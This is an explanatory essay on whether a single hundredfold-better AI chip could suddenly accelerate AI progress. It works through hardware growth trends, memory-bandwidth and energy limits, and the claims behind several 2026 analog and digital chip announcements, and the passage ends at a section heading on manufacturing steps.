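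Packaging joins several pieces of silicon and their memory into one component. An AI chip's main memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of vertically stacked memory chips with very wide data connections (SemiAnalysis, *Scaling the Memory Wall*). McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute* lists better packaging among the ways to put more memory close to the arithmetic units. Manufacturers can keep improving packaging for some time. But when they join two pieces of silicon and sell them as one chip, the speed per chip doubles while the cost of each operation may hardly change.

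If the easiest gains from specialization and precision are over, the 1.6-fold trend may slow down. A large leap from conventional chip design would then be less likely, but any leap that did happen would be further above the trend.

### How many years is a hundredfold jump?

If a quantity grows by a factor of g each year, a hundredfold increase takes

t = ln 100 / ln g years.

For speed per chip, g = 1.6, so the time is 4.61 / 0.47, or about 9.8 years. The table gives the same calculation for the other trends.

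| Measure | Growth per year | Years for a hundredfold gain | Source of the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per watt, leading machines | 1.34 | 16 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Speed per chip, AI chips in general (16-bit) | 1.38 | 14 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Speed per dollar since 2023 | 1.49 | 12 | Epoch AI |
| Speed per chip, leading machines | 1.6 | 10 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Speed of a leading AI supercomputer | 2.5 | 5 | Pilz and colleagues |
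| Capacity of the largest data center | 3.3 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Training compute of leading language models | 5 | 2.9 | Epoch AI |

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity as the years of progress a jump represents at the previous rate, minus the years that actually passed. Suppose a chip appears two years after its predecessor and is a hundred times as fast and a hundred times as efficient. Its efficiency would be 14 years ahead of the trend, which AI Impacts would class as a moderate jump. Its speed would be about eight years ahead, short of the ten-year minimum. If a laboratory replaced all its chips with the new one and trained a model for the usual length of time, its training compute would be less than one year ahead of the trend.

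The trends differ so much because developers have had other ways to get more compute. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites an estimate that about 40 percent of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, 33 percent from longer training runs and 27 percent from better chips. If these are shares of the growth on a logarithmic scale, the fivefold annual increase is the product of 1.9 from more chips, 1.7 from longer runs and 1.5 from better chips. OpenAI, for example, has increased its compute mostly by expanding its data centers. Epoch AI reports that their power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, and that more efficient hardware raised the growth in OpenAI's compute only from threefold to about fourfold a year.

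Training compute is the more relevant trend for judging whether AI would suddenly move ahead of schedule, and by that measure a hundredfold chip is much less dramatic than it sounds. But that comparison depends on training costs continuing to rise about 3.5-fold a year, which they can't do forever. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if the trends up to 2025 continued, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. A hundredfold chip would matter most if developers could no longer add chips or lengthen their training runs. Training compute would then grow only as fast as chips improve, and the leap would again equal about ten years of progress.

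Nvidia's AI chips became about a hundred times faster between 2016 and 2022. The P100 cost $5,700 in 2016, and the H100 cost $34,000 in 2022, about six times as much. The H100 also does seventeen times as much computation per dollar, which makes it about a hundred times as fast. This improvement was quicker than the usual trend, partly because the P100 came before tensor cores. An H100 would have astonished people in 2016, but there were two generations of chips in between, and those who bought each one saw only a series of large improvements.

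### Why faster arithmetic is not enough

These growth rates mostly describe peak speed, which a chip reaches only if its memory can supply data fast enough. Engineers estimate the useful speed with the roofline model. It uses the arithmetic intensity of a task, I, which is the number of operations the chip performs for each byte it reads from memory. If the chip's peak speed is P and its memory bandwidth is B, then

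useful speed = the smaller of P and B × I.

On a graph of useful speed against intensity, this looks like a sloping roof that flattens at I = P / B. Memory limits the chip to the left of that point, and arithmetic limits it to the right.

The chip from the earlier example has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a bandwidth of 5 × 10¹² bytes per second, so it reaches its peak only on tasks with at least 200 operations per byte. When it serves one user, it performs only 2 operations per byte, which limits its useful speed to 10¹³ FLOP/s. If it serves u users at once, it can use each number u times and perform 2u operations per byte.

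Now compare it with a chip that has a hundred times the arithmetic speed and the same memory:

| Users served at once | Operations per byte | Ordinary chip, useful FLOP/s | Chip with 100 times the peak speed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10¹³ | 10¹³ | none |
| 100 | 200 | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | none |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁶ | 10 times |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁷ | 100 times |

The new chip is no better until it serves more than a hundred users at once, and it reaches its full advantage only at ten thousand. Real systems do worse because the chip also has to store and read the intermediate results of each user's conversation, which other users can't share.

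Training makes better use of fast arithmetic. To multiply two square matrices with n rows each, a chip performs about 2n³ operations and moves at least 3n² numbers, so at one byte per number the intensity is up to 2n/3. The ordinary chip can reach its peak with matrices of 300 rows, but the faster one would need 30,000. Developers can make the matrices larger by processing many training examples together, but the chips also have to exchange results with one another. Suppose this exchange takes up 10 percent of a training run and the rest is arithmetic. Making the arithmetic a hundred times faster reduces the total time to 0.1 + 0.9/100 = 0.109 of the original. The run is only about nine times faster, and the chips spend most of it waiting for results from one another.

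So a God chip would need memory and connections fast enough to keep up with its arithmetic, and these have improved slowly. Adrian gives a doubling time of 4.1 years for the memory bandwidth of AI chips, against 2.3 years for their computing speed. At that rate, a hundredfold gain in bandwidth takes 27 years, longer than any entry in the earlier table. More recently, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, bandwidth has risen two- to threefold with each generation of graphics processors, so a hundredfold gain would take four to seven generations. Memory latency, the delay before requested data starts to arrive, has not improved.

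Chip companies know about this problem and have spent a growing share of their money on it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* reports that memory made up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components by the end of 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that the total memory bandwidth of the chips shipped since 2022 has grown 4.1-fold a year and, separately, that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year. The two totals may not be strictly comparable, but they give no sign that memory as a whole is falling further behind.

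A measure that includes memory can even show faster progress than one that counts only arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes an index that combines FLOP/s with memory and communication between chips. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A breakthrough could therefore come in memory, and people who watched only FLOP/s would miss it.

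Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but faster memory. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, published by an investment firm, says this higher bandwidth gives the H200 1.9 times the H100's throughput. But the H200 also has 76 percent more memory, according to Epoch AI, which lets it serve more users at once, so bandwidth probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

### The least energy a computation can use

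Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, published the argument for this limit in 1961. The limit can be derived from a thought experiment about a simple memory.

A box containing a single gas molecule can store one bit, which is 0 if the molecule is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right half. To erase the bit, someone has to bring the molecule to the left half without knowing where it started. They can do this by slowly pushing a piston in from the right until the gas occupies half the volume.

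A gas of one molecule at temperature T in a volume V has a pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The work of compressing it from V to V/2 at a constant temperature is the integral of the pressure over the change in volume:

W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT × ln(V / (V/2)) = kT ln 2.

The molecule has the same average energy at the end as at the beginning, so all of this work leaves the box as heat. No cleverer method can avoid it. Erasure turns two possible states into one, which lowers the entropy of the memory by k ln 2, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is

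1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

(Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the factor ln 2, but the difference is tiny compared with their other uncertainties.)

An H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, so each operation uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. This is about 250 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. Not all of the difference is waste, since one operation involves many bits, but physics still leaves a lot of room for improvement.

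A practical circuit can't work close to Landauer's bound, because heat makes its electrons jump around at random. If an energy barrier E separates a transistor's two states, the chance that heat will flip the transistor at a given moment is roughly e^(−E/kT). With a barrier of only kT ln 2, the chance is one half, which makes the transistor useless. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second, so its transistors have nearly 5 × 10²⁷ opportunities to fail in a year. To keep the expected number of errors in that year below one, E has to be about 64 kT, or 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about ninety times Landauer's bound. This calculation is simplified, but the result falls within the range that Ho and colleagues use for the energy of switching a transistor, from 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules.

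### The ceiling for conventional chips

Nearly all processors today use CMOS, a way of building logic from pairs of complementary transistors. Ho and colleagues estimated the maximum energy efficiency of a CMOS chip. They considered 4-bit operations, since short numbers need the least energy, and added up the energy for switching transistors and for charging the wires between them. Leakage, the current that flows through a transistor even when it is off, was small enough to ignore under most of their assumptions.

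The energy used by the transistors is the energy per switch multiplied by the number of switches per operation. A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, and typically about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in each cycle, so the minimum is about 30 switches per operation. The estimate allows for up to 3,000 to cover control circuits and other overhead.

For the wires, the energy per operation is

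E = c × L × N × V²,

where c is the capacitance per meter of wire (how much charge it takes to raise its voltage), L is the average length of a wire, N is the number of wires charged and V is the supply voltage. Ho and colleagues let c range from today's value to a tenth of it, although it has hardly changed in fifteen years. They let L range from 12.5 to 190 nanometers, compared with perhaps 240 today. For the voltage, which is about 0.7 volts today, they allowed anything from 0.6 down to 0.1.

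The voltage matters most because the formula squares it. At 0.1 volts, charging a wire takes one forty-ninth of the energy it takes at 0.7 volts. But some researchers cited by Ho and colleagues think a practical circuit needs at least 0.5 volts, and 0.5 volts would only halve the energy. Transistors also switch more slowly at low voltage, so the most efficient possible chip would not be the fastest.

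Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and calculated the ceiling for each draw. The typical ceiling was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They assumed that the energy of an operation grows with the square of the number of bits, which makes the ceiling for 16-bit operations 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule, about 207 times the efficiency of the H100.

The estimated ceiling is uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction (one standard deviation), so it could easily be anywhere from 40 to 1,000 times the H100. If the possible values follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a two in three chance that CMOS can reach a hundredfold improvement on the H100 and about a one in six chance that it can reach a thousandfold one. A God chip that does a thousand times more arithmetic per joule is therefore probably impossible in CMOS. A hundredfold chip is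 probably possible, but ordinary progress from the H100 of 2022, at a factor of 1.34 a year, would pass that level in the late 2030s anyway and reach the estimated 207-fold ceiling in about 2040.

The true limit for a whole system may well be lower. Ho and colleagues counted mainly the short wires inside the arithmetic unit and left out moving data to and from external memory. In their list of typical energy figures, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules and reading one bit from memory takes about 5, so reading a 16-bit number takes as much energy as about 500 operations. Unless memory improves as well, a perfect arithmetic unit would save little energy on any task that reads a lot of data. They described their work as a first attempt that better data on wires and voltage would improve.

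The ceiling also limits how cheap computing can become. In 2023 an H100 sold for about $30,000, and its electricity over five years cost about $3,000 at American industrial prices. If the chip were free, the total cost would fall only elevenfold. Even with free hardware, engineers would have to cut the energy per operation at least ninefold to make computing a hundred times cheaper.

### What could pass the ceiling

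The ceiling applies to digital CMOS chips that throw away the energy in their circuits after every operation and keep memory separate from logic. At the ceiling, a 4-bit operation uses about 2,500 times the Landauer minimum for erasing 30 bits, so other kinds of computer could in principle use much less energy.

Reversible computing is an attempt to recover energy that ordinary chips lose as heat. An ordinary chip charges a wire through a switch and later drains it to ground, turning about CV² joules into heat, where C is the capacitance of the wire. If the voltage rises gradually over a time t, the loss in charging falls to about (RC/t) × CV², where R is the resistance. Charging ten times more slowly cuts this loss to a tenth, and the circuit can return most of the remaining energy to the power supply. But the circuit also runs ten times slower, so a designer would need ten times as many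 circuits to do the same amount of work per second. That could be worthwhile in a data center where silicon is cheap and power is expensive, but it means using many slow circuits rather than one extremely fast chip.

To get below Landauer's bound, a reversible machine would also have to avoid erasing information. An AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four inputs, so nobody can tell from a 0 which input produced it. Reversible gates keep enough extra output to reconstruct the input, and the machine later runs the calculation backward to clear the extra bits without erasing them. Ho and colleagues note that engineers would have to substantially redesign their devices even for the gradual charging, because signals have to arrive at exactly the right times.

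Superconducting computers have to run very cold, typically at around 4 kelvin, but the cold doesn't reduce the total minimum energy set by Landauer's bound. The bound, kT ln 2, is 75 times smaller at 4 kelvin than at 300, but even an ideal refrigerator releases 300/4 = 75 joules into a room at 300 kelvin for every joule it removes from the circuit, which exactly cancels the advantage.

Any real gain would have to come from circuits that waste much less energy than transistors do. If we assume the refrigerator uses 500 joules for each joule of heat it removes, the cold circuit would have to perform a 4-bit operation with less than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules to beat the CMOS ceiling. That is not much more than the energy for one reliable switch in the calculation above. The circuit would also need dense memory that works in the cold, or moving data in and out would use up the energy it saved.

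Optical computing uses light in place of electric charge. Light doesn't have to charge a wire to carry a signal, so it is most useful for moving data over longer distances, where electrical connections waste the most energy. Light can also do arithmetic. For example, passing a beam through a material that dims it by a chosen factor performs a multiplication. The result is an analog brightness, which a detector and a converter have to turn back into digital numbers. At the CMOS ceiling, a 4-bit operation uses the energy of about 1,700 photons of the infrared light used in telecommunications. The lasers, detectors and converters together would have to use no more than that per operation. The best hope is to spread the energy of conversion over many multiplications. An optical device that multiplies a list of n numbers by an n × n matrix converts about 2n numbers and does n² multiplications,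 so the conversion energy per multiplication falls as the matrix grows. Like the chip with fast arithmetic and slow memory, it would have an advantage only on large batches of work.

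## Chips claimed to be a hundred times better

In 2026 four teams announced AI chips with claimed gains of 13 to 478 times over existing hardware. If one of these chips did all AI work a hundred times faster at the same cost and power, it would come close to the leap that the God chip story depends on. No team has shown this so far. Two of the chips were fast at special kinds of calculation, and the figures for the other two are mostly forecasts by their manufacturers.

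### A memory chip that maps the brain

The 478-fold figure comes from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (Cai, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) describes a chip that reconstructs the folded surface of the brain 50 to 478 times faster than the A100, an Nvidia GPU from 2020. Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) makes the chip sound like an artificial brain, but the comparison is only about timing. Signals take tens of milliseconds to travel through the cortex, and the chip finishes one round of its calculation in 2.12 milliseconds, but a brain still does far more computation in that time.

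The program takes data from an MRI scan and gradually bends a closed surface until it fits the folds of the cortex. A small neural network computes how fast each point of the surface should move, and a solver moves the points in short steps. In the simplest version, a point at x moves to

x + Δt × f(x),

where f is the network and Δt is the length of the step. If the step is too long, the surface ends up in the wrong place, and if it is too short, the program wastes time. An ordinary computer tries a step, estimates the error and tries again with a shorter step if the error is too large.

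The new chip does this work inside its memory. The memory cells are memristors, components whose conductance depends on the currents that have passed through them. When the chip applies a voltage V to a cell with conductance G, a current of G × V flows, so the cell multiplies the two numbers. Currents that meet on a shared wire add up. A grid of cells can therefore multiply a matrix by a list of numbers at once, and the network's own numbers never leave the memory. Each cell has up to 16 levels of conductance, so it can store up to four bits.

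The conductance of these cells drifts slowly after the chip sets it, which engineers normally treat as a defect. Cai and colleagues learned to control the drift and used it to set the length of each step, so the chip doesn't have to search for the right length digitally. In *利用物理特性实现存内计算*, a Chinese translation of the commentary that *Science* published with the paper, Zheng and Valov (2026) praise this as a way to compute with a material's imperfections.

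The speedup depends heavily on how much error the user accepts. On a surface with 1.9 million points, the A100 took between 1.83 and 21.47 seconds and the new chip between 3.85 and 426 milliseconds, according to a Chinese-language news report by 陳, *突破半世紀技術瓶頸！中國造出全球首款神經動力晶片*. Maier (2026), in *Turning a Flaw into Feature*, matches the shortest times to the loosest error setting and the longest to the strictest, so the new chip's speedup fell from 478 times to 50 times as the setting tightened. The team that built the chip produced all these figures, and its comparison with the A100 combines hardware measurements with simulations, according to the paper's abstract. Compared with other specialized chips for the same kind of calculation, the new one was 4 to 36 times faster and used 12 to 25 times less power.

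The neural network in these tests was tiny. Maier reports that its matrices had at most 128 rows and 128 columns, and that each number takes two cells. The chip has about 147,000 cells, enough for at most 73,500 numbers. A language model with 100 billion numbers would need about 1.4 million arrays of this size. Each array covers 0.28 square millimeters, so together they would cover nearly 0.4 square meters, as much silicon as about 470 H100s. Engineers could make the cells smaller than this chip's 40-nanometer process allows, but Zheng and Valov list more basic open questions: whether the cells can reliably hold more levels, whether the drift stays under control over a wider range of temperatures, and how errors build up over long runs.

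### Amdahl's law

Even if the memristor chip could run part of a large AI model, the rest of the model would still run at the old speed. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall effect. Suppose a fraction p of the running time benefits from a speedup of s, and the remaining 1 − p stays the same. The program then takes (1 − p) + p/s of its original time, so the overall speedup is

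S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If a 478-fold speedup applies to half of a program's running time, the program takes 0.5 + 0.5/478, or about 0.501, of its original time, so it runs only about twice as fast. The table shows other cases.

| Share of the work that the chip speeds up | Overall speedup if that part is 478 times faster | Overall speedup if that part takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
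| 90% | 9.8 | 10 |
| 99% | 83 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 324 | 1,000 |

For most programs, the share of the work that benefits matters much more than the headline speedup. To make a program a hundred times faster overall, a chip that is 478 times faster would have to handle 99.2 percent of the work. The law also applies to energy, with p as the share of a program's energy used by the improved part.

The memristor chip is an example. Zheng and Valov write that, on a conventional machine, moving the network's numbers between memory and processor accounts for about a quarter of the delay in this kind of calculation. Removing that movement completely would make the program only 1.33 times faster. The chip therefore had to speed up the other parts as well, which is why it was so useful that the drifting conductance removed the search for the right step length. But few other programs include such a search.

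### A circuit that settles on the answer

In November 2026 the Chinese company Anatrix presented the AX100, a chip that solves a matrix equation in under 100 nanoseconds. Global Times reports that the company calls it the first fully integrated analog chip to do this in a single step. An analog chip represents numbers as physical quantities such as voltages, while a digital chip uses strings of bits.

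A matrix equation, Ax = b, is a set of n equations with n unknowns. The standard digital method eliminates the unknowns one by one and needs about n³/3 multiplications and about as many additions, so doubling the number of unknowns takes eight times as much work. An analog chip stores the matrix A as the conductances of a grid of cells. If the voltages on the grid are x, the currents that come out are Ax. Amplifiers in a feedback loop adjust the voltages until these currents balance the input currents, b. The chip then reads the voltages, which are the solution.

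Sun, Pedretti and colleagues (2019) published this idea in *Solving matrix equations in one step with cross-point resistive arrays*, seven years before the AX100. The main difficulty since then has been precision, because nobody can set the conductances exactly. Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips*, reduced the error by correcting the answer repeatedly. In one of their tests, the circuit's answers were off by 19 percent on average. They put such an answer back into the equation, measured how far Ax was from b, used the same imprecise circuit to solve for a correction, and repeated the process. If every round leaves an eighth of the previous error, eight rounds leave 1/8⁸, or about one part in 17 million, which is 24 bits of precision. In practice they needed nine or ten rounds.

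The method works only if the chip can multiply by A precisely to check each answer. Zuo and colleagues therefore split every number into three-bit slices, stored the slices in separate arrays and combined the results. For a problem with four unknowns and 12-bit numbers, three rounds took 288 low-precision multiplications of a matrix by a list of numbers. Each multiplication is very fast, but together they involve much more work than "one step" suggests.

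Their largest experiment had 16 unknowns. The solving circuit was an array of 8 × 8 cells on a circuit board, and a personal computer controlled the system. The headline of Live Science's *China solves 'century-old problem' with new analog chip* gives a speed 1,000 times that of high-end Nvidia GPUs. According to a benchmarking calculation in the paper, the approach "could offer" that speed and 100 times better energy efficiency. Some of the same researchers had explained in an earlier paper, *BlockAMC* (Pan, Zuo and colleagues, 2024), that larger arrays are hard to build because manufacturers struggle to make them without faulty cells and because the individual devices are imperfect.

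The AX100 puts this technology on a commercial chip. According to IT之家's *世界首颗：单次矩阵方程求解时间小于 100 纳秒*, which cites the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, it draws about 80 milliwatts while it solves an equation. In 100 nanoseconds that comes to 8 billionths of a joule. Neither outlet gives the number of unknowns in the test, which makes an enormous difference. An H100 at its peak efficiency would need about 2 billionths of a joule for 16 unknowns, less than the AX100. For 512 unknowns it would need nearly 8,000 times as much energy as the AX100. (The calculation is generous to the H100, which would not get near its peak on such small problems.)

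Anatrix ran its wireless tests on 128 × 128 matrices, which a mobile base station uses to separate the signals of different phones. The company reports 20 to 207 times the throughput of digital chips and GPUs, and 28 to 61 times the energy efficiency. So an analog chip may well outperform digital ones by a factor of a hundred at a task that consists almost entirely of matrix equations.

Training a neural network is a different task. In ordinary training, software calculates the slope of the error with respect to each number in the model and moves that number a little way down the slope. A second-order method also uses the curvature. It replaces the slopes g with the solution x of Hx = g, where H is the matrix of curvatures, so it takes long steps where the slope changes slowly and short ones where it changes quickly. It can need fewer steps, but it has to solve matrix equations. For a model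 with 2.72 million numbers, the full H would have over seven trillion entries, so practical methods replace it with many small matrices.

Anatrix tested a second-order method on two models. The cost of updating the model's numbers fell by 92 percent in the first, a factor of 12.5 (1/0.08), and by 56 percent in the second, a factor of 2.3 (1/0.44). If updating made up half the cost of a training run and nothing else changed, the cost of the whole run would fall by a factor of 1.9 for the first model and 1.4 for the second.

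Even this may give the chip too much credit. IT之家 attributes the savings to the second-order method, which a digital chip could also run. The two models had 2.93 million and 2.72 million numbers, and a model with 100 billion is more than 30,000 times larger. In the usual training of a large language model, most of the computation goes into finding the slopes and very little into updating the numbers. The AX100 would help there only if the second-order method greatly reduced the number of steps.

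Another analog chip from the same Peking University group shows how a very large gain shrinks on a complete task. Soha's *Trung Quốc phát triển chip analogue nhanh gấp 1.000 Lần* reports that when the group trained recommendation systems on datasets about the size of those of Netflix and Yahoo, that chip was 12 times as fast as advanced digital processors and over 200 times as energy-efficient. By Amdahl's law, speeding up 92 percent of the work 1,000-fold would also make the whole task about 12 times as fast. This is only an illustration, because the circuits and comparisons differ, but a twelvefold speedup is still impressive.

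Some people hope that analog computers could solve problems that no digital computer can. In theory, a machine that stored perfectly exact numbers could do this, because a single exact number can contain unlimited information. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) explains that this power disappears once a machine must tolerate even tiny disturbances, as every real machine must. Analog chips can then solve exactly the same problems as digital ones. Their possible advantages are in speed and energy use, and noise limits those too. According to IEEE Spectrum, the start-up EnCharge AI tries to reduce the noise by adding up charges instead of currents, and claims up to 20 times the performance per watt of competing chips.

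### Two chips for running language models

The Dutch company EUCLYD and the American company Tensordyne are making digital chips for inference, which is closer to what most AI companies need. IO+'s *EUCLYD takes aim at Nvidia with 100x more efficient AI chip* (December 2026) reported that EUCLYD's first chip had run a complete language model in the laboratory. The chip uses 4.1 picojoules to multiply two numbers and add the result to a total. The hundredfold advantage in energy and cost is the company's estimate for a much larger system that it plans to have in full production from 2028.

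At its peak, an H100 uses about 1.4 picojoules for a 16-bit multiplication and addition. EUCLYD's chip was measured at nearly three times as much, although Samsung made it with an older 8-nanometer process and IO+ doesn't give the precision of the numbers. EUCLYD expects a future 2-nanometer version to use less than 1 picojoule.

The planned system is a rack of 32 chip packages that draws 125 kilowatts and should do about 256 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at what IO+ calls medium precision. That comes to 0.98 picojoules per multiplication and addition, so the plan seems to be based on the 2-nanometer chips. If medium precision means 16 bits, the rack would do only about one and a half times as much arithmetic per joule as an H100 at its peak.

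Most of a hundredfold gain would therefore have to come from keeping the arithmetic units busy. EUCLYD plans to give each package a terabyte of very fast memory, which should reduce the time the units spend waiting for data. How much this helps depends on the model and on how many users share the GPU in the comparison. EUCLYD estimates that the rack will produce 7.68 million tokens (fragments of words) per second. Even running at the lowest precision without a pause, the rack could reach that rate only with a model that uses fewer than about 67 billion numbers per token. IO+ doesn't name the model or the competitors behind the estimate.

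If the system arrives in 2028 with a hundred times the energy efficiency of the best chips of 2026, it would be a moderate discontinuity of about 14 years and the closest thing yet to the first part of the God chip story. The company would also have announced it two years in advance.

Tensordyne, which promises a smaller improvement, announced in June 2026 that it had sent the design of its Napier chip to be manufactured (Mujtaba, 2026, *Tensordyne's 3nm Napier AI Chip Promises 13x Higher Token Throughput Than Blackwell*). The chip stores numbers as logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition, a much simpler operation for a circuit. For example, to multiply 8 (2³) by 32 (2⁵), the chip can add the exponents 3 and 5, which gives 2⁸, or 256.

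The drawback is that ordinary addition becomes harder. To add 8 and 32, the chip has to compute

log₂(8 + 32) = 5 + log₂(1 + 2³⁻⁵) ≈ 5.32,

and the last term needs a table or an approximation. Neural networks need about as many additions as multiplications, so the benefit depends on how cheaply the chip can approximate that term without making the model worse. Logarithms don't reduce the energy of fetching numbers from memory either, except by making the numbers shorter. Tensordyne tries to save there by putting a lot of fast memory on the chip itself.

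Tensordyne claims 17 times as many tokens per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell generation and 13 times as many per second. It published both figures while still preparing a first trial deployment. The speed figure seems to compare whole racks. Mujtaba's description suggests that a Napier rack holds four groups of 72 chips, while the Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs. If so, 13 times the speed per rack would be a little over three times the speed per chip. If customers confirmed it, the claim about tokens per watt would be the more important of the two. At the usual rate of improvement, a 17-fold gain in efficiency takes nearly ten years, so Napier would be about eight years ahead of the trend that runs through Blackwell.

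### The chip as large as a wafer

Manufacturers normally cut each round silicon wafer, 300 millimeters across, into many chips. In 2019 the American company Cerebras introduced a processor that takes up almost a whole wafer. Spicer (2022), in *The Biggest Chip In the World*, describes a later generation of this processor, a square of silicon about 8.5 inches on each side, with 2.6 trillion transistors and 850,000 processing units. It was far larger than any other chip, with 57 times the area of an H100 and 32 times as many transistors.

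Each of its transistors, however, uses about as much power as one in an ordinary GPU. The wafer draws 20 kilowatts, or about 8 billionths of a watt per transistor, while an H100 at 700 watts uses about 9. Cerebras largely used existing manufacturing methods, and its main achievement was supplying so much power to a single piece of silicon and cooling it with water. Processors spend less time waiting for one another because the signals between them stay on the silicon instead of traveling through cables between separate chips. Spicer writes that a Cerebras system is about a tenth the size of an equivalent conventional one.

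Spicer also writes that the chip finishes in minutes what takes other computers weeks. If that were true of AI training in general, the chip would be about a thousand times faster, and every large laboratory would have had a strong reason to switch to it. But he doesn't name a model or the computers in the comparison, and the training compute of leading language models kept growing at its usual rate, mostly on GPUs and Google's own chips.

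AI progress did not jump partly because developers could already get a wafer's worth of silicon by connecting several dozen GPUs. The connections waste time and energy, but they let developers keep adding chips. The 200,000 chips in xAI's Colossus of 2025 have about as much silicon as 3,500 wafers, if each chip is about the size of an H100. The wafer-scale chip was a large jump in the size of one component, like the steamship *Great Eastern*, but it made much less difference to what a developer could compute on a given budget.

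### Quantum, optical and thermodynamic computers

Stories about a sudden breakthrough often involve a quantum computer. Quantum computers use states that combine many possibilities, and for certain problems an algorithm can make the wrong answers cancel out. Ulmann and colleagues note that the gain appears to be enormous for problems such as factoring whole numbers. But a neural network mostly multiplies ordinary numbers, and no known quantum method generally speeds this up when the computer must read in billions of numbers and output ordinary results.

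A more widely useful quantum method, Grover's algorithm, searches N possibilities in about 0.79 × √N steps. For a trillion possibilities, it needs about 785,000 steps, while an ordinary search needs 500 billion on average. If each quantum step takes ten microseconds, the quantum search takes about 8 seconds. An ordinary accelerator that does 10¹⁵ operations per second, and needs a thousand operations to check each possibility, finishes in half a second. The quantum computer would be faster on much larger searches, but training a neural network isn't a blind search, because the slope of the error gives a direction at every step.

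Optical computers are better suited to neural networks, but they still need electronics for memory and for most of the steps between the matrix multiplications. If the multiplications took 90 percent of the time and light made them instantaneous, the whole computer would be at most ten times faster, by Amdahl's law. Converting signals between light and electricity would also take time and energy.

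Thermodynamic computers use the random jiggling caused by heat, which other designers try to suppress. A circuit at a given temperature spends more time in low-energy states than in high-energy ones, so an engineer can get random samples with almost any desired pattern by setting the energies of the states. Such a circuit can also solve a matrix equation. If its energy is ½xᵀAx − bᵀx, and A is symmetric and gives the energy a single lowest point, the state x fluctuates around the solution to Ax = b, and the average of many readings approaches that solution. But the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of independent readings, so each additional decimal digit requires a hundred times as many readings.

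This would help most with models that do a lot of random sampling, such as some image generators, if designers can rebuild them to suit the circuit. Language models do very little random sampling. One with 100 billion parameters does about 200 billion operations to calculate the probabilities for the next token, then makes one random choice.

### What a convincing claim would need

A chip maker could demonstrate a hundredfold improvement for AI by running and training a whole current model on its chip, having someone else measure the results, and comparing them with those of the best chip on sale. None of the four announcements of 2026 meets all of these conditions.

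| Chip | Largest model in the reported tests | Training | Who produced the figures | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memristor chip | Matrices of up to 128 × 128 | No | The research team, partly by simulation | Nvidia A100 (2020) |
| AX100 | 2.93 million numbers | Yes, two small models | The company | Not named for the training tests |
| EUCLYD | An unnamed language model | No | The company | Unnamed "leading competitors" |
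| Napier | None | No | The company | Nvidia Blackwell |

Timing a whole model is the best way to account for Amdahl's law, because the total time includes everything the chip does badly. The model should also be too large to fit in the chip's fastest memory, since current models rarely fit.

Training is harder for a chip than inference, especially for an analog chip. A model's numbers can stay fixed for months during inference, but training changes all of them at every step. Zuo and colleagues set each memory cell by writing a value, checking it and correcting it, and Ulmann and colleagues list reprogramming such numbers among the major challenges for analog AI. Four bits per cell are also too coarse for most training updates. They allow only 16 levels, so the smallest possible change is about 7 percent of the full range, and training usually changes a number by far less. A chip that only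 runs finished models could still matter a great deal, since developers also use inference to produce training data. But a laboratory would need other hardware to train its next model.

Independent measurement is useful even when no one suspects fraud, because a company knows which tasks suit its chip and will naturally choose them. Public benchmarks such as MLPerf remove that choice by having chip makers run the same models under common rules.

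A new chip has to be compared with current chips, because chips keep improving. Nvidia has released two newer generations since the A100, so beating the A100 doesn't show that a chip beats Nvidia's current products. A promised chip can also lose part of its advantage before it is produced. If the energy efficiency of leading machines continues to improve by a factor of 1.34 a year, a system with a hundredfold advantage over the chips of 2026 will have only a 56-fold advantage over those of 2028, when EUCLYD plans to start full production.

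## From a working prototype to enough chips to matter

A few working chips can't train a large model. Somebody has to manufacture more of them, attach memory, write software and install everything in a data center. Jalapeño, an inference chip that OpenAI designed with the chip company Broadcom, has the fullest public record of these steps of any recent chip.

### The steps, and how long they take

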